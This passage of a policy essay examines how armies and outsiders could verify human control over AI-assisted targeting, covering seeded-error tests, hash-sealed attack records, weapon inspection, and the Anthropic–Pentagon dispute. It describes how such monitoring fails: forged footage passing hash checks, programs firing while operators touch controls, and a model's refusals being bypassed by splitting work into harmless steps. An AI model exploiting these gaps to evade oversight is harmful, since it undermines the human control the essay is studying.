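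Telling people which cases were tests can also mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no false threat may wrongly assume it is safe. An officer who rejects a target and then sees "this was not a test" might take the message as a reason to approve it. The software should show this message only once the refusal is final, and a different person should handle any request to reopen the case.

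Officers will also try to game the measures. They can refuse unimportant targets to meet an expected override rate of more than 5 percent, or leave files open to meet a minimum review time. Seeded errors are harder to game, but an officer may notice a pattern, such as every false target having a file created at midnight. Replaying real mistakes from earlier operations would make the tests more realistic, and replacing them regularly would stop officers from memorising them. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10 percent of its false images a year. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which probably makes cheating more tempting.

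### Comparing decisions with what the strike hit

After a strike, analysts use images and other intelligence to judge what the weapon hit. An army can compare their findings with the original recommendation, as Feldstein proposed in testimony that Military Times reported. To make this comparison possible, the record of each strike must include the identifier of the recommendation behind it. Without that identifier, officials may be unable to connect a death to a decision, as happened after the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

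Assessments can also miss mistakes in choosing targets. A crater in the right place confirms that the missile hit the building on the list, but it doesn't show whether that building was a school. A refused target produces no strike to assess, so this method can't show which refusals were mistakes.

Critics can fairly object that nobody will ever know whether many strikes hit the right targets. Suppose assessors can settle 500 of the 881 approved strikes and find that 10 of them hit wrong targets. The real total could then be anywhere from 10 to 391. Investigators could choose 50 of the 381 unsettled strikes at random and investigate them more thoroughly, using witnesses, hospital records and footage from other aircraft. If they find that 2 of the 50 hit wrong targets, the best estimate for all 381 is about 15, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 52. That range is wide, but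 much narrower than 0 to 381. Any of the 50 that investigators still can't settle should stay in the results as unknown, because counting them as correct would make the force's record look better when investigators learned less.

### Cost and secrecy

Most of the log requires no work from the reviewer, and blind re-review takes less staff time than commanders at war might reasonably fear. At the pace of the war with Iran, about 340 targets a day, re-examining a random tenth for 15 minutes each would take eight and a half hours of work a day. A large headquarters can spare that time, but a small unit under attack may have nobody available. Its commander could suspend the checks, as long as the log recorded who suspended them and for how long.

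A list of the errors that reviewers miss would show an enemy which disguises work, so secrecy is also a concern. The army can protect the list as it protects its target files, and give it only to a small group outside the chain of command that approves strikes. Outsiders wouldn't see the list, so they would need other evidence that the log was genuine, such as cryptographic seals that reveal later changes.

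### What armed forces are known to do

No public source shows that in 2025 or 2026 an armed force planted errors in live targeting to see whether staff caught them, or had a second team do a blind review of a sample of its decisions. Some may have done so secretly. The closest reported example is the Israeli army's check of several hundred names from Lavender, but that tested the software's list, not the officers who later approved targets.

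In the Netherlands, TNO researchers Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) propose a broader check in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*. They recommend checking periodically during operational use whether people still have meaningful control, and changing the system if they don't. The paper doesn't specify what to measure, but the share of seeded errors caught would be an obvious candidate.

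The Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets encourage monitoring AI systems in use, but the department has been slow to put them into practice. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in its implementation plan were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where officials discuss such problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting how often it should meet.

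The Pentagon has become less able to find out what its strikes hit. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America, told Airwars it had no infrastructure for handling reports of civilian casualties. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the department developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that reorganisation explained some of the disruption, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

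*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of the programme. If that part includes the abandoned database on civilian harm, a field recording the recommendation behind each strike would let analysts compare AI-assisted strikes with others.

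## How outsiders could verify human control

An army's own commanders may trust its logs, but a foreign government or a parliament also needs some assurance that the army hasn't invented or altered them. Examining the weapon provides little assurance because, as Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible*, the same drone could attack by remote control or on its own, depending only on its control software. Armies would regard inspection of that software as far too intrusive, and they could load a different version as soon as the inspector left.

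A United Nations report alleged in March 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Kallenborn (2025) recounts in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the head of Turkey's defence industries denied this use but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Without a trustworthy record of the attack, outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true.

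### Sealing the record of an attack

Altmann, a retired physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, thinks outsiders should check after an attack whether a person controlled it. He and Mark Gubrud, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, first set out a method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), which proposes that a state keep the record of each attack and give a treaty body only a hash of it.

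A hash is a short code that a mathematical function calculates from a file. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) gives the example of a standard function that turns the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, into 64 characters. The same text always produces the same code, but a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, and finding a second text with the same code is practically impossible.

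The following attack uses invented details.

1. At 14:02:05 an operator marks a truck on the screen. The control station records the video and data shown to the operator, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander each have a physical key that identifies them.
2. At 14:02:26 the operator fires. A "glass box" at the station, so called because its hardware and software are public, calculates the hash of the record. The hash begins "7c1e", and the box stores it with the time.
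3. At 14:02:28 the missile leaves the drone. A second glass box on the drone stores that time and a hash of the drone's own data.
4. A second later, the station sends its hash and time to the drone over their communications link, and the drone's box stores them too.
5. In June, inspectors from the treaty body visit the base and copy the contents of both boxes.
6. In September, villagers claim that the drone attacked with nobody in control. The treaty body asks for the record, recalculates the hash and again gets "7c1e".

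The match means that nobody has changed the record since the box stored its hash. The times show that the command came before the launch, and the copy on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that station. If the recorded launch time were earlier than the command, the state would have to explain the discrepancy. If the drone's clock ran three seconds slow, though, an attack that a human ordered could look autonomous.

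Because the inspectors didn't see the hash until June, a state that could secretly open the glass boxes before then could have replaced both the record and its hash. Altmann suggests that control stations could send their hashes to a national server, from which the treaty body could download them more often.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash protects a false record as well as a true one. Suppose a program selects and attacks the truck, and the control station adds old footage of an operator's hands to the real video before the glass box calculates the hash. The forgery will then pass every later check. Video-generating software has made such footage easier to fake than it was in 2013. Cameras that seal each frame as they record it would make this forgery harder, though they could still film a staged scene.

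Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is "difficult" to prove that a command came from a particular person. An operator might leave the key in the console all day while a program sends the commands. The video of the operator's hands is meant to expose this, but the program could wait to fire until the operator touches the controls for some other reason.

An accurate record of a person pressing the button may not show that the person made a decision. Article 36's imagined operator, who fires whenever a light comes on, would produce a valid record. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. The record can show that an attack failed this standard, for instance if the screen displayed only the words "enemy truck". If the operator had 21 seconds of clear video, an investigator would know that the operator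 could have checked the target, but not whether they did.

The record may also begin too late. In Altmann's version, it starts immediately before someone selects the target, which makes sense for a drone operator watching a road. At Minab, a record that started at the missile controls would probably have shown a person giving the launch command, which nobody disputes. It would have left out the analyst's note and the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed, because those were part of the planning. To verify human control over decision-support systems, a state would also have to seal its planning logs.

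Supervised defences are another gap in verification, because when a ship's gun fires automatically, there is no human command to record. Altmann leaves the question of how to include automatic close-in defences to further research.

The treaty body could check some records at random and investigate others because of a specific suspicion. Suppose a state makes 2,000 attacks in a year and forges the records of 20 that no person controlled. A random check of 100 records would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one forgery, and a check of about 280 would have a 95 percent chance. If investigators recognise only half the forgeries they see, a check of 100 would have about a 40 percent chance of exposing one. Random checks would never find attacks by undeclared drones without glass boxes, because those attacks would not be on the list being sampled.

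Grounds for suspicion therefore have to come partly from outside the records. If a missile hits a village and no declared weapon has a matching entry, the missing entry is evidence. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, and they argue that a state would find it hard to hide the large tests needed to develop a capable autonomous weapon. Their argument is plausible for a swarm meant to destroy tanks, but much less so for a small drone whose autonomous mode is a software setting.

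### Secrecy and jamming

Real-time monitoring would give an enemy useful information, so the state keeps its records and hands over only those the treaty body requests. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. He thinks the scheme would cost very little, because armed forces already record their remote attacks.

The treaty body's database would contain the time of every attack as well as the hashes, so a thief who stole it would not get only "gibberish", as Gubrud and Altmann claim. The hashes would be meaningless to the thief, but someone who could match the entries to control stations could see how busy each station was and when its crews tended to rest. Waiting some months before handing over the times would reduce this risk but give a cheating state longer to tamper with the boxes.

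A state may also want to show who gave a command without revealing how good its cameras are. A single hash doesn't allow this, because recalculating it requires the whole record. The state could instead hash each part of the record separately and deposit one hash calculated from those hashes. It could then disclose the part that identifies the operator, together with the hashes of the other parts. The software would have to add random characters to short entries such as an operator's number, or an outsider could hash every possible number until one matched.

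None of this forces a state to hand anything over. A state can justify refusing by saying that the war isn't over or that the record would reveal its tactics. A treaty could count repeated refusals as a violation, but the states with the most to hide would probably resist that clause.

Jamming causes a more basic problem for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack. Altmann has a different procedure for these, in which the weapon sends its data to the control station beforehand and the station calculates both hashes. If jamming broke the link, the record would end there, as with the Ukrainian drones. This would leave a gap even in an honest state's record, so a dishonest state could switch off the link itself and blame the enemy.

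### Inspecting the weapon and its wreckage

Mittelsteadt wants inspectors to examine weapons before anyone uses them. To avoid the objection that such inspections are intrusive, he divides a weapon into parts. Inspectors could examine the part that releases the missile, which he calls a verification zone, but not the navigation or operating system. A small program called a checkpoint would sit between the open and closed parts and pass on a command to fire only if it came from an approved source.

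The arrangement resembles the separate gate that stopped Borghoff and colleagues' simulated drone, and has a similar advantage in that an inspector could understand a short checkpoint program much more easily than the targeting software. Inspectors could store a hash of the program and compare it at the next visit, or attach a device that broadcasts the hash continuously. This partly answers Altmann's worry that the state could load different software after an inspection. If the hash covered all the weapon's software, every legitimate update would look like a violation, but the checkpoint should seldom need to change.

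A cheating state could feed the device an old copy of the program while the weapon runs a different one. Mittelsteadt also suggests monitoring the faint radio signals a computer gives off as it runs, which might change if someone altered the code. He acknowledges that this needs more research, that many present weapons are too interconnected to divide neatly, and that opening any part to inspection creates some risk of cyberattack. The checkpoint also can't identify who is at the approved control station, so it will let a command through even if a program there sent it.

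Outsiders can gather other evidence without the state's cooperation. Kallenborn proposes looking for reactions too fast for a person and groups of drones too large for their operators to control. A fast reaction is ambiguous evidence because a person may have approved the attack in advance. Kallenborn notes that drones following a pre-programmed route can resemble a swarm that makes its own decisions. Stronger evidence would be 200 drones separately changing course in response to an ambush when the unit had only three operators.

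Investigators can also collect crashed drones. If a wreck has no receiver for remote commands, Kallenborn considers this strong evidence that the drone operated by itself. He also treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone had no autonomous capability. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because an ordinary processor can run AI software and may be good enough for a small drone. His caution seems right for the cheap drones that investigators are most likely to find.

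A chip found in a drone's wreckage is weak evidence of whether anyone used the drone autonomously, because a Ukrainian drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres may contain the same chip as one that chooses its own targets. Flight logs would be more informative, but sophisticated military drones may encrypt their logs or self-destruct. Kallenborn therefore recommends combining wreckage with intercepted orders and other intelligence. Such intelligence may convince the government that gathered it, but that government may be unable to show it to anyone else.

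### How often states have accepted inspectors

Arms-control agreements often have no inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups: those that an independent body verifies, those under which states report on themselves, those that provide only for consultation, and those with no oversight. The last group is the largest, at nearly 40 percent.

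Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. They conclude that states accept inspectors when they feel highly vulnerable to one another but still have some mutual trust, and that this combination is rare.

The work came out of a two-day research event, and it counts a minor regional agreement the same as a major nuclear treaty. The essay's heading also gives 40 percent as the share of regulated *weapons* without oversight, but the figure is the share of agreements. A lack of oversight also doesn't mean that states cheat. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding "dumdum" bullets, which have no compliance measures. However, a doctor who can recognise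 an injury from a blinding laser can't tell from a victim's wounds whether an officer had time to refuse the strike.

Tefera and colleagues suggest that willing states leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty, as they did for cluster munitions. That process had a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so no single state could block it. The United States, Russia and China were not among the 111 states that signed the resulting treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could give willing states a place to develop and test glass boxes, but the arsenals that worry other states most would initially lack them.

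### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies might seem able to verify human control without waiting for a treaty, because they build the models and can set conditions on their use. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026 over two such conditions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes much of the dispute's history.

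The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work.

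Anthropic argued that its models weren't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic also offered to help move the work to another supplier if the department wanted one.

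Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports the Pentagon's position that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, without private vendors dictating how. There is a good argument for this, since elected governments answer for military decisions in a way that companies don't, and a commander may need to know before a battle that software won't refuse a lawful task. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He meant a company's veto over a government, which wouldn't make any operator more able to refuse a strike.

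Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though she noted that the department may choose its own suppliers. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers risks from "any person" and, on the majority's reading, doesn't require hostile intent. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The judges said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

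On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision was public by late November.

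The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes his CNBC interview, he also said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions in the California court's account.

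Other suppliers appear to have accepted broader terms. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. Hegseth's order doesn't prove what each company signed, and a contract could combine the phrase with other limits. But "any lawful use" alone adds no requirement for human control, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons and the law of war doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each attack.

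### What a supplier can see on a classified network

If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits, the company would still have had almost no way to tell whether anyone was breaking them. The California court's order describes the limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the technology or directly see how the military used its models. The version for national security customers included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitor couldn't block anything.

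Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, gave similar testimony. According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), he wrote that staff couldn't log in to change or disable a model during an operation, and that updates needed the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also told the appeals court it had no "kill switch". These statements helped Anthropic's case, since the Pentagon had accused it of being able to interfere with operations. But they are better evidence than a company's account of itself usually is, because the government later backed away from its claim about hidden access and Judge Lin treated the lack of access as undisputed.

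Access to the prompts wouldn't show whether a human is in control either. Suppose a military program sends Claude an image and asks what kind of vehicle it shows. The request could be identical whether an officer will study the answer for ten minutes or another program will fire as soon as it reads "enemy truck". A supplier that could see the timing might notice thousands of requests arriving faster than any staff could read them, but it wouldn't know which answers led to attacks.

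For the same reason, training a model to refuse wouldn't guarantee human control. A model could reject an explicit request to run an autonomous weapon, but a user could divide the work into harmless-looking steps such as labelling images and calculating distances. The appeals court was concerned that such training gives a supplier too much power over military operations, but the training may be too weak to safeguard the veto.

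Suppliers can contribute more before deployment. They know which mistakes their models tend to make, and the military could use those mistakes as seeded errors in its tests. Axios notes that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. The company that makes the targeting interface is better placed to monitor reviews than the company that makes the model, because its software handles the officer's clicks and could record how long each file stayed open. It still needs the military's permission to see those records, and it has a commercial incentive to report favorable results.

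Suppliers could be given more access despite secrecy. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, so a contract could in principle have let its cleared staff examine a sample of records. But a company that reported a violation might lose its contract, and Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million. An independent auditor with the same clearance and no product to sell would have less to lose by reporting a violation.

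### Which outsiders can check which conditions

The table compares what each kind of outsider could learn about the five conditions for a real veto. It assumes that a treaty body has the hash scheme and that an inspector general has full access to an army's logs.

| Condition | Treaty body | Legislature | Inspector general | Supplier of the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Can see what the screen showed in attacks it asks about | Depends on reports and witnesses | Can compare the screen with other intelligence | Can't see the screen |
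| Enough time | Can check the recorded times, if the record starts early enough | Can demand figures | Can check the times in the logs | Can't see when the officer decided |
| Able to recognise an error | Sees some approved mistakes but no refusals | Can require seeded tests and ask for the results | Can run or observe seeded tests | Knows the model's errors, not the officer's |
| Free to refuse | Sees almost nothing | Can hear witnesses, who may fear for their careers | Can interview crews in confidence | Sees nothing |
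| Refusal stops the attack | Sees no stopped attacks | Can demand test reports | Can watch a test | Usually has no access to the weapon |

The hash scheme records attacks but not refusals, so the treaty body might be unable to distinguish a force whose officers refuse one target in ten from one whose officers have never refused any. Better cryptography wouldn't fix this. States could add refusals to the scheme, but they would then have to seal every recommendation, including those that never came close to an attack.

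An inspector general could see the most but isn't fully an outsider, because the office belongs to the department it inspects. It can only recommend changes, and in its 2026 review of civilian protection, a senior official disagreed with one of its recommendations. A rival government also has little reason to trust another country's inspector.

Legislatures, unlike inspectors, can change the law or withhold money. But they have trouble getting information in time, as members of Congress found when the Pentagon held back its report on Minab. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such reports would help with failures that a company finds in its own tests, but a company could report failures during operations only after the Pentagon told it what had happened.

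These outsiders could cover some of one another's gaps. Altmann suggests that states could begin without a treaty, by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary as a confidence-building measure. Within a single country, the army could send a hash of each day's complete decision log, including refusals, to the legislature's auditors, who would learn nothing about the targets. If an inspector general later asked for a particular day's log, the auditors could confirm that it matched the hash the army had sent before anyone knew which strikes would be questioned.
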